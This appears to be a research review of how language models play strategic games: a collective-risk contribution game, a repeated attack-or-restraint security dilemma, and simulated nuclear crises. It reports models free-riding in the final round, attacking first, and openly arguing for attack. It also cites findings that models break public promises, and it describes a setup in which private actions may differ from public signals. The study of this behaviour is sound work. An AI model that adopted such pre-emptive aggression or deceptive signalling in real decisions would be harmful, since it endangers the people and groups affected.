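| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100 | 80 |
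| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | | |

For every model except Grok, the average contribution at positive risk levels below one half was within 0.2 units of the average at levels of one half or higher. People respond much more strongly to risk. Huynh and colleagues note that in the original human experiment, which had the same rules, half the groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

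Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a pattern of contributing nothing at zero risk and 20 units at any positive risk, which resembles the play of an extremely cautious player, but it was not always that cautious. Its groups missed the target in 23 of 100 games at positive risk, each time because too many players skipped the last payment, risking their remaining money to save 2 units.

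Models with the same success rate can have very different earnings. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's groups reached it after about seven rounds, and their players then contributed another 13 units each. At p = 0.9, Grok's players ended with less than 2 units on average, when giving nothing would have been worth 4.

Qwen3-235B failed in the opposite way. Its players gave 2 units in almost all of the first nine rounds, which brought the pool to 108, and then 95 per cent of them gave nothing in the tenth. All of its groups would have reached the target if the players had repeated their ninth-round moves.

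By the tenth round, stopping is a poor choice even at low risk if the other five players are going to give. A player who has given 18 units has 22 left. Giving 2 more leaves it a certain 20, while stopping is worth 22 × (1 − p), or 19.8 at p = 0.1 and 2.2 at p = 0.9. A player who expected the others to stop would be right to stop too, since it could supply only 4 of the missing 12 units. But Qwen stopped just as often when the others' fair shares would have been enough without it, so the round number explains its behaviour better than any forecast of the others' moves.

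GPT-5.6 Luna did take the pool into account. Across all the games with the original prompt, it gave nothing in the last round in 2 per cent of cases where its contribution was needed and in 53 per cent of cases where the others could reach the target without it. This is sensible for one player, but the group can miss the target when all six players do the same. Luna's self-play groups reached the target in 92 per cent of games when the pool stood at exactly 108 before the last round, but in only 27 per cent of the 26 games in which they were ahead of schedule, because each copy left the remaining contributions to the others.

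### Hints, moral wording and a stated goal

The prompt may have suggested the fair share, because it mentioned an average of 2 units per player per round and gave the example that contributing 2 every round leaves a player with 20. Huynh and colleagues deleted both phrases and reran the game at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. No model contributed significantly less. Gemini kept to 2 units per round, which a player can calculate without the hint by dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds. Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units, so its groups always reached the target but earned half as much as before. The hint had apparently lowered contributions by Qwen and Grok.

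The researchers did not run this control at zero risk (p = 0). Every prompt at that risk level kept the two phrases, so the hint may still account for some of the giving there.

The original prompt was also morally loaded. It called the pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster", and said the group "must" reach the 120-unit target. It never told the players what to aim for. The researchers first replaced the loaded phrases with neutral ones, then added an opening paragraph telling each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions.

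| Model | p = 0, original | p = 0, neutral | p = 0, neutral with goal | p = 0.1, neutral with goal | p = 0.9, neutral with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

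Neutral wording changed little. When the prompt stated the goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk, which suggests that they had contributed before because the prompt left the aim open, not because they misunderstood the rules. At p = 0.1 they went back to contributing the fair share, as a very cautious player would.

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to the fair share at high risk. At p = 0.1 its players contributed 7.7 units each, which were wasted because none of those groups reached the target. They could still expect about 29 units each, compared with 20 if they had contributed the fair share. Qwen contributed somewhat more at high risk than at low risk but never reached the target. At p = 0.9 its players could expect 3 units each, less than if they had given nothing.

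*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in a four-player public goods game, where telling the models to maximise their final earnings left contributions near zero. Keeping the money always earns a player more in that game, so a model can follow the instruction without considering probabilities. The collective-risk game is harder because the most profitable choice depends on the risk of loss.

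Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal and never told the players to maximise the group's payoff, so their results can't separate the effect of a clear goal from the effect of a selfish one.

They also reworded the whole prompt twice and, in a separate test, set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which makes answers less random. Only Grok's average changed by more than 1 unit. Under one rewording it fell from 35.1 to 20.6, so Grok's overpayment depended on particular phrases. The share of Qwen players that skipped the last payment also depended on the prompt, ranging from 41 to 100 per cent across all the versions.

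### Correct answers and unchanged play

A model might contribute the same amount at every risk level because it can't work out what the risk implies. To test this, Huynh and colleagues questioned one player in rounds 1, 5 and 10 of each of 150 self-play games. They used separate requests, so the answers could not affect the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, but the prompt contained those answers.

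A harder question asked whether a player gets more cash on average by contributing 2 every round in a group that reaches the target or by contributing nothing in a group that misses it. The right answer changes at p = 1/2. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. At p = 0.1, 97 per cent of the three models' answers in the first and fifth rounds were that contributing nothing gives more cash. Yet the same players contributed an average of 20.1 units at p = 0.1, almost the same as the 20.3 they contributed at p = 0.9.

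The question described two finished outcomes and did not cover how the other players would react. But the numbers are the same against five players who steadily contribute their fair share. At p = 0.1, a player who gives nothing makes the group miss the target and expects to keep 36 units, while one who gives 20 keeps 20. Concern for the others is a weak reason to contribute here, because if one player gives nothing, each of the other five expects 18 units instead of 20, but the group's expected total rises from 120 to 126.

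The answers and the play could still be consistent if the players were strongly risk-averse, since the question was about averages. Risk aversion would not explain the contributions at zero risk (p = 0), where the researchers did not ask the question.

In all 90 of its answers, Qwen picked giving nothing as the better choice, whatever the risk, but it gave 18 units in every game in which it answered. Grok's answers were correct 46 per cent of the time. In the first round it always picked giving nothing as the better choice, and its answers were correct more often later in the game.

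Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated what models value from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks. They then used the estimates to try to predict the models' play in a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a game about a shared resource. These estimates did not predict play consistently, but estimates based on one game helped predict play in the others. A model's behaviour in a similar game is therefore better evidence of how it will play than its responses to questionnaires and choice tasks.

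### Five scripted partners

In another 1,000 games, a single model played with five scripted partners that all followed the same rule. Huynh and colleagues found the best response to each script by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves.

If the partners always give 0, the group cannot reach 120. If they always give 4, they reach it by themselves after six rounds. In both cases, the model's best response is to give nothing, whatever the risk. If the partners always give 2, they supply 100 units, and the model decides whether the group reaches 120. Its best response is then to give nothing if p is below 1/2 and a total of 20 units if p is above 1/2.

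The fourth script was meant to copy the group. Each partner opened with 2 and then gave the allowed amount nearest to the average of the other five players' last contributions. With four partners giving 2 and the model giving 0, 2 or 4, that average is 1.6, 2 or 2.4, so the nearest allowed amount is always 2. Like every other script in the experiment, this one therefore could not punish or reward the model, and the models played almost exactly as they did with partners who always gave 2.

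The next table shows the average total contribution over five risk levels. The last two columns count only units given after the outcome was settled.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 | Given too late, partners give 0 | Given too late, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
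| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The models contributed something in all 1,000 games. Their contribution exactly matched a best response in only 186 games. In each of those they gave 20 units, their usual contribution, which happened to be optimal.

This standard is too strict for the early rounds. The models did not know that their partners were following scripts, and a player may reasonably contribute at first to find out what the others will do. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 4.5 units in total when its partners gave 4, about what it usually gives in two rounds. That reason for contributing no longer applies once the outcome is settled. After that point, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped almost completely, while Qwen and Grok went on giving.

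The prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, so Qwen and Grok may have failed to add up the pool. Neither version had a reasoning stage, and all five models were instructed to output only their decision. The study never compares the same model with and without reasoning, so it does not isolate its effect. Reasoning would probably help with the addition, but it would not necessarily make the models more cooperative, since earlier work cited by Huynh and colleagues found that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games.

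The controls also don't cover more capable models. The researchers deliberately chose production models that a business might run in large numbers. Pal and colleagues' mixed results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 don't make clear what stronger models would do.

When partners gave a fixed amount, their script explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The risk level, alone or in combination with the script, explained at most 5 per cent, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always chose the best response. These four models therefore responded strongly to their partners and very little to payoffs. Grok's total depended mainly on its own first move, which it usually kept repeating. It opened with 4 units in about half its games.

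Reciprocity poorly describes how the other four models responded. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less to partners who gave nothing, as a reciprocator would, but they also gave less to the most generous partners, whose contributions made the models' own unnecessary. Qwen gave most when its partners gave nothing, as if trying to make up the shortfall alone, though 40 units could not cover it.

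### How one missed payment sinks a group

Huynh and colleagues then paired every model with every other, with one model filling between one and five of the six places and the other filling the rest. These 1,500 games used the original prompt and risk levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows how often groups reached the target with and without Qwen.

| Model | Six copies | Five copies and one Qwen | One copy and five Qwens |
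|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Gemini's perfect record with copies of itself depended on every player contributing exactly the fair share. After nine rounds of 2 units from each of six players, the pool holds 108. If five Geminis then add a total of 10 and Qwen adds nothing, the pool ends at 118, 2 units short of the target. At p = 0.9, each Gemini's 20 remaining units are worth 2 on average and Qwen's 22 are worth 2.2. If Qwen had also added 2, all six players would have kept 20 units for certain. In mixed groups with exactly 108 units in the pool before the last round, Qwen gave nothing in 92 per cent of its decisions and Gemini in 0.1 per cent.

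Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok tolerate the same partner because they usually contribute more than necessary. The extra money is a loss in self-play, but in a mixed group it can make up for a payment that someone else misses. Ranking the models by their self-play earnings would put Gemini ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 and would not show this advantage.

Qwen was in 323 of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target. Changing all its last-round zeros to 2 and keeping every other move the same would have brought 298 of those 323 groups to the target of 120. This is only arithmetic, because the other players might have behaved differently if Qwen had.

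*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that last-round defection became more common during training. Avalon-M1-Mini, a model trained by reinforcement learning on collective rewards, played a public goods game at several stages of its training. At step 100, no player contributed in the final round in 23 per cent of runs, rising to 71 per cent from step 150 onwards. Holding back in the last round of a public goods game is profitable. Qwen may have learned the same behaviour and applied it to a game where the last payment can decide the outcome, though the experiment does not test this.

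Generous partners also changed how much the other models gave. With five Grok players in the group, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 16.1, while Qwen still gave 20.8. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved money mostly by stopping once the pool was full, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna was already giving less before then.

### Which model spreads when successful models are copied

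Businesses may replace a model that earns little with one that earns more. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of the five models would spread if this happened repeatedly. Agents play in randomly drawn groups of six, and each model's payoff is its average over the groups it could be in. One agent compares itself with another and switches to that agent's model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the other agent's average payoff minus its own. This is the imitation rule from the rescaling study. Occasionally a new model enters with a single agent, and it either takes over the whole population or disappears before the next one enters. The table gives the model that dominates in the long run and the share of the time it does so.

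| Risk | 6 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | Qwen3-235B, 89% | Qwen3-235B, 100% |
| p = 0.5 | Qwen3-235B, 66% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 100% |
| p = 0.9 | Qwen3-235B, 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 100% |

With six agents, the whole population is a single group. All its members share the same pool and the same lottery, so whoever contributes less earns more, even if the group fails as a result. At p = 0.9, one Qwen among five Geminis earned an average of 9.52 units, while the Geminis earned 9.16, down from 20 without Qwen. Because Qwen was still 0.36 units ahead, a Gemini agent that compares its earnings with Qwen's switches to Qwen with a probability of 59 per cent.

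With 30 agents, most Geminis never meet the newcomer. Any one of them has a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with the single Qwen, so its average payoff is

(24/29) × 20 + (5/29) × 9.16 ≈ 18.1.

Qwen damages every group it joins and still gets 9.52. The chance that a Gemini agent copies Qwen falls to about 0.02 per cent. Gemini becomes the favourite in populations as small as seven agents at p = 0.9 and eight at p = 0.5.

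At p = 0.1, the expected loss from missing the target is too small to reverse the order. In a group that ends at 118, Qwen's expected payoff is 19.8 units and each Gemini player's is 18, while everyone in a successful group keeps 20. Once Qwen is common enough that most groups fail, it earns more than Gemini in a population of any size.

Gemini's dominance at p = 0.5 also depends on other models. A single Gemini has almost no chance of taking over a group of 30 Qwens, because it contributes its share and the group still fails. Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributes more than its share, has a 52 per cent chance of taking over the Qwens, and a single Gemini then has an 87 per cent chance of replacing the Claudes.

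Copying the better earner can therefore leave everyone worse off in a small population. With six agents at p = 0.9, the models that selection favours reach the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. Which models selection favours also depends on which ones are available. Without Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna leads in the population of six at all three risk levels, and without Gemini it leads in the population of 30 at p = 0.5 and 0.9. All these payoffs come from the original prompt, under which Qwen almost always skipped the last payment. Without the equal-split hint in the prompt, only 41 per cent of Qwen players skipped it, and the researchers did not repeat the selection analysis with that version.

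## A repeated game of attack or restraint with two and three players

Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game in which every player chooses in each period to attack or do nothing. The game stops after the first period in which anyone attacks, an outcome Chupilkin calls a war. Any player can therefore end the game in the first round, whereas in the collective-risk game one skipped payment can make the whole group lose its money, but only after ten rounds.

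Chupilkin presents the game as a security dilemma, a term from international relations. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the term to describe how the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. A navy that protects a country's own shipping, for example, can also raid its neighbours' coasts. Unlike states, Chupilkin's players cannot arm or defend themselves. They can only strike or hold back, so the game isolates the fear of being struck first. It also leaves out gradual escalation, which *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines in simulated nuclear crises.

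The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers. Attacking alone is best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. This is the ranking of the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S).

Chupilkin ran four versions of the game. In the baseline, two players don't know how many periods the game will last. The second version adds a third player. In the third version, two players are told that the game lasts exactly ten periods, and in the fourth, two players can send public messages. In all four, the program stopped after ten peaceful periods, even when the players didn't know it would.

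The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and two that the results label only "Anthropic Sonnet" and "Google Gemini". Each played 20 games of each version. That accounts for all 320 games, so every game must have been between copies of the same model.

Because the game ends at the first attack, it cannot measure reciprocity or forgiveness. Nobody can retaliate, and a player who is still choosing has seen only restraint. Chupilkin also did not vary the payoffs. His results cover how willing the models are to attack first, and how that changes with a third player, a known end or messages.

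### War rates, timing and attackers

The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. Each model's figures are calculated from its overall average and the changes between versions, both of which Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Google Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
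| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Anthropic Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

Chupilkin stresses that each change worked in the same direction for every model, except that messages could not lower Sonnet's rate, which was already zero. GPT-5's results are weak evidence of this pattern because, with 20 games per cell, its 5-point rise with a third player and its 5-point fall with messages each amount to one game.

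The pattern also held when he left out any one model and when he adjusted for the models' different starting levels. Both checks reuse the same games, so they can't show whether the results depend on the prompt's wording, including the loaded word "attack".

The next table counts the wars by when they began and how many players attacked.

| Version | Wars | Began in period 1 | Began later | One attacker | Two or more attackers |
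|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 51 | 1 | 25 | 27 |
| Three players | 65 | 59 | 6 | 14 | 51 |
| Known end | 80 | 60 | 20 | 28 | 52 |
| Messages | 34 | 33 | 1 | 27 | 7 |

In the baseline, games with no attack in the first period almost always stayed peaceful. Attacks were evenly split between one-sided and mutual. Chupilkin interprets this to mean that in some games one player exploited or pre-empted a peaceful opponent, while in others both decided to attack.

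The split between one-sided and mutual wars needs no such explanation, because two copies of a model with the same information often gave different answers. If two copies of GPT-5 each attack independently with probability a, war breaks out with probability 1 − (1 − a)². Setting this equal to 0.95 gives a ≈ 0.78, and the same calculation gives 0.68 for Gemini and 0.5 for GPT-5 Mini. At these rates, independent choices would produce about 26 one-sided wars and 26 mutual ones, which is almost exactly what happened.

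### When striking first pays

Whether attacking is sensible depends on numbers that the prompt does not contain. Suppose that the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, that nobody earns anything after an attack, and that each peaceful period has a 0.5 chance of being followed by another. Lasting peace is then worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6 points. Let Q be the chance that someone else attacks in the first period, and suppose that peace lasts if nobody does. The expected payoffs are:

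- Attack: 5(1 − Q) + 1 × Q = 5 − 4Q
- Do nothing: 6(1 − Q) + 0 × Q = 6 − 6Q

Attacking is better when Q is above 0.5. If the same risk returned in every period, peace would be worth less, and attacking would be better once Q exceeded about 0.16. The 0.5 threshold fits the baseline better because nearly all of its wars began immediately.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, analysed a game of this kind, in which an attack ends play, and distinguished two motives for war. The predatory motive is what a player gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, here 5 − 6 = −1. The preemptive motive is what a player gains by attacking an opponent who is also attacking, here 1 − 0 = 1.

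If both players know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as attacking a peaceful opponent brings no gain. But if each player has a slightly different private estimate of its value, each must also worry about what the other will conclude. Peace then lasts only if the two motives add up to less than zero. In the example they add up to exactly zero, so a small change in any payoff could determine whether peace lasts.

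GPT-5's written reasons were mostly about protection. In one baseline game, it called attacking the "maximin, risk-dominant choice". Attacking is the maximin choice, the one with the best worst case, because it rules out the lowest payoff. A ranking of the payoffs isn't enough to determine whether attacking is also risk-dominant, meaning better against an opponent equally likely to attack or do nothing. In the example, the two choices tie, and doing nothing is better if players expect a longer game.

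Sonnet used the same unknown length to justify restraint. It wrote that it would signal cooperation by doing nothing in the first period, and later that attacking would give up a continuing series of good outcomes to get the best outcome once.

Chupilkin sorted all these reasons by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 50.8 per cent were about cooperating because the players did not know when the game would end, and 27.9 per cent were about precaution or pre-emption. These shares reflect Sonnet's reasons more than those of the other models, because a peaceful game yields ten periods of reasons from each player and an immediate war yields only one. If every player wrote one reason per period, Sonnet produced about 60 per cent of the baseline total.

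The war rates can't show whether the models attacked out of fear or for gain, because an attack here both protects the player and offers the highest payoff. Experiments with people have separated the two motives. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) uses a first-strike game in which a player can disable the other, who loses all past earnings and most future ones and can no longer strike back. The attacker gains no money. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), which extends the game, reports that this fear led up to 80 per cent of players to strike.

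Lowering T below R in Chupilkin's game would remove the gain from attacking a peaceful player but leave the fear of being attacked. Raising S would instead reduce that fear and leave the gain. In the example, raising the victim's payoff from 0 to 0.5 makes attacking the better choice only if Q is above two-thirds, although the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. Jervis considered the loss from being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma, so S would be the first payoff to vary.

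### The effect of a third player

With one opponent, Q is simply that opponent's chance of attacking, q. With two opponents who decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is

Q = 1 − (1 − q)².

If attacking alongside anyone else still brings 1 point, a player should attack when Q exceeds 0.5, which with two opponents happens when q is above 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29. Suppose a player thinks each opponent has a 40 per cent chance of attacking. Against one opponent, attacking is worth 5 − 1.6 = 3.4 and doing nothing 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, so the player should do nothing. Against two, Q is 0.64, attacking is worth 2.44 and doing nothing 2.16, so the player should attack, even though each opponent is no more likely to attack than before.

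How much room this leaves for peace depends on the expected length of the game.

| Continuation probability | Value of lasting peace | Attack one opponent if q exceeds | Attack two opponents if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The baseline prompt gives no continuation probability, so two models with the same view of their opponents could reasonably choose differently.

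Adding a third player to Chupilkin's games raised the war rate from 65 to 81.3 per cent. Some rise was expected because there was one more player who could start a war. If each copy had attacked as often as in the baseline, about 71 per cent of the three-player games would have ended in war. The other 10 points came from models attacking more often, mostly Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games.

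Chupilkin also treats the shift towards joint attacks as a sign of broader escalation. More than one player attacked in 51.9 per cent of wars in the baseline and 78.5 per cent in the three-player version. But three players attacking independently at the baseline rates would already produce about 75 per cent. All three players attacked in 33 wars, compared with about 18 expected at the baseline rates, which is a better sign that behaviour changed.

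The models' written reasons fit the calculation above. GPT-5 wrote that "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst". The share of reasons about precaution or pre-emption rose from 27.9 to 34.4 per cent. Sonnet usually chose restraint, but in one game it described the tenth period as a natural point for everyone to defect.

People can react far more strongly to extra players. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, used a repeated game with a 75 per cent continuation probability, in which cooperation succeeds only if every member of the group cooperates. Among experienced players, 50.3 per cent cooperated in the first round in groups of two and 3.5 per cent in groups of four. When the researchers cut the gain from defecting from $9 to $1, first-round cooperation was 79.2 per cent in groups of four and 35.7 per cent in groups of ten.

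Vespa and colleagues point out that the effect depends on how a player thinks the others' choices are related. A player who expects all the others to choose alike faces the same risk from three opponents as from one, so in the example the threshold for attacking would stay at 0.5. This belief would make sense for a model that knew it was playing copies of itself. But Chupilkin's baseline prompt mentions only another "agent", and the copies' choices in that version look independent.

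Larger groups can also undermine cooperation when there is no threat of attack. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Selfish strategies dominated in groups of 64 in all three games, while groups of four kept more cooperation in two of them. These results came from selection changing which strategies were common, whereas in Chupilkin's experiment the same models chose differently when they faced a new situation.

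### A known last period

Every game with an announced length of ten periods ended in war. Chupilkin attributes this to backward induction, and the same reasoning appears in some of the models' responses. Gemini wrote "I will use backward induction" and concluded that the only consistent strategy was to attack from the start. GPT-5 wrote that because attacking is best in the last period, in every period it is at least as good as doing nothing.

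That conclusion is right for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after a defection. Here it depends on the size of the payoffs. In period ten, attacking is better whatever the other player does, so both attack and earn P. In period nine, a player facing a peaceful opponent can attack and earn T, which ends the game, or wait and earn R now and P in the last period. Waiting is better if

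R + P > T.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player in the next-to-last period earns 5 points by attacking and 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both players attack in the first. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the outcomes rank in the same order, but waiting earns 4 + 2 = 6 points, more than the 5 from attacking. Nine periods of peace followed by a mutual attack is then an equilibrium and gives each player 9 × 4 + 2 = 38 points. Attacking immediately is also an equilibrium, but it gives each player only 2.

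The result also depends on what happens after an attack. If the war brought both sides P in every remaining period, attacking in period nine would earn T + P and waiting would earn R + P, so the argument would hold for any payoffs with T above R. Under the baseline prompt in the annex, however, the game ends immediately after the period of the attack, and the prompt gives no later payoffs. This most naturally means that players earn nothing more. If so, the ranking alone does not justify GPT-5's and Gemini's conclusion. The prompt also contains no instruction to maximise the total over all periods, which both calculations assume.

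The models may have reproduced the textbook result for a game of known length and applied it to different rules. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found something similar in a weaker, instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters. That model cooperated more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was fixed, but it did not work backward from the last round. The paper concludes that the model retrieved a strategy associated with each type of game. GPT-5 and Gemini went further by writing out steps of the backward argument, but they did not check whether it still held under the new ending rule.

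The timing of the wars also fits Chupilkin's reading less well than the 100 per cent rate suggests. He says that knowing when the game would end often seems to have made conflict start earlier instead of causing opportunism in the last period. Compared with the baseline, however, the known end added only nine wars in the first period and 19 later. Of the 20 games that began peacefully, 18 broke down between periods three and nine and one in period ten. Chupilkin's average of 1.7 peaceful periods before war implies that those 18 wars began, on average, in about period eight.

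So about two-thirds of the additional wars look like players trying to attack shortly before the end. A player who expects the other to attack in period ten has a reason to attack in period nine if T is greater than R + P, and a player who expects an attack in period nine has a reason to attack in period eight. The pooled figures don't show which models waited, but Sonnet is the obvious candidate because it never attacked in the baseline.

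The Gemini 3 models never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games. Trust and reputation came up often in their written reasoning through round nine, but in round ten the reasoning turned to strategy and defection. A peaceful player in those games could survive one defection and respond, whereas in Chupilkin's game a player who waits one period too long gets the worst payoff and cannot respond.

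Players in the baseline didn't know the game would end after ten periods, so they could not reason backward from the end, and the limit is no reason to call their peaceful play a mistake. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected this error in its own first version, which had compared play under a hidden 15-round limit with the prediction for a known one. Chupilkin's comparison avoids the error because both versions of the game had the same limit and differed only in whether the players knew it.

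### Messages without commitment

In the version with messages, the war rate fell to 42.5 per cent. The messages were public and not binding, and did not change the payoffs. Chupilkin argues that they let the models build shared expectations of peace.

The timing makes this doubtful. The number of wars in the first period fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the entire reduction. The baseline prompt requires an action, a message and a reason in a single reply. If the version with messages used the same format and the players answered separately, no player had read a message before choosing its first action. The prospect of public communication would then have lowered the attack rate, perhaps because it suggested a cooperative setting.

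Chupilkin says that in one of the GPT-5 games, one player proposed peace and the other replied "I'm attacking now", so the second player may sometimes have seen the first one's message before acting. A version of the game that announces a public channel but delivers no messages would show how much of the effect comes from reading messages.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* avoids this uncertainty by showing both players' messages before either acts. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. Messages raised the share of cooperative moves by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game. They also reduced how often players changed their move between rounds, from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent of the time. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore come from less erratic play, which would also matter in a game where a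 single stray attack cannot be undone.

Free conversation can increase cooperation far more among people. When Vespa and colleagues let groups chat before the game in which four players had almost never cooperated, first-round cooperation rose to 95 per cent and later cooperation to 80 per cent. In another treatment, they shortened the expected length of the game until cooperation was only just an equilibrium, and chat no longer led to successful cooperation. Chat helped people coordinate on an outcome that the incentives already supported. Chupilkin's prompt does not specify how strong those incentives are.

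The models used the public channel in different ways. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly promised to do nothing and asked whether the other player would do the same. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust, and later congratulated the other player on the number of peaceful periods they had completed. Gemini most often appealed to the long-term gains from peace (35.9 per cent of its messages), but it openly argued for attacking in 9.1 per cent.

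GPT-5 was the most inventive model. In one game, it proposed that a player who wanted to end the peace should announce this one period ahead, so that both could attack together. Each player would then get P, whereas in a surprise attack the attacker gets T and the other player gets S. But a player who planned to attack would do better by giving no warning, and the game would be over before anyone could punish it. A promise to give warning can therefore work only if the players value keeping it, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models easily break public promises for their own benefit.

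GPT-5 proposed rules in 29.2 per cent of its messages and openly argued for attack in 48.6 per cent. Only two of its 20 games with messages stayed peaceful. Because those two lasted all ten periods, they could account for more than half of its messages, so the 29.2 per cent may reflect two unusually long conversations more than GPT-5's normal approach.

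## Simulated nuclear crises between three models

Chupilkin's game ends at the first attack, so a player can't make a limited move and see how the other side responds. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London lets two players escalate step by step from diplomatic protest to nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself.

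Payne cites two earlier studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and did not meaningfully distinguish between opponents with different characteristics. Payne objects that such studies usually involve a single decision or very simple payoffs, which leaves little room for reputation or learning.

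### How a turn works

Each turn has three stages, and the program passes the text from each stage to the next. In the reflection stage, the model judges whether the opponent's past actions matched its announcements, and how good its own judgement is. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it writes a public signal of what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. It must also explain how the action relates to its forecast.

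The model chooses from 30 options, which it sees only as verbal descriptions. The program gives each a hidden value. The table shows some of them.

| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
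| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat against major cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Both players choose at the same time. According to one passage in the appendix, the signals let players communicate within a turn, but according to another, opponents see them only on the following turn, together with the action. If the second description is right, a false signal can influence the opponent's moves only on later turns, by changing what the opponent expects.

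Each model sees the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. Major betrayals, in which the opponent took nuclear-level action far beyond its signal, stay in the record longer. They lose about 15 per cent of their weight each turn, so about a fifth of the original weight remains after ten turns.

Any action at 125 or above also has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one that is one to three steps higher. The program notifies only the player who had the accident.

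### What the rules reward

After each turn, the player who chose the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a territorial lead of 5 points wins the game. If both players launch a conventional assault, neither gains territory. If one uses a tactical nuclear weapon and the other launches a conventional assault, the gap between their actions is 370 points in favour of the first.

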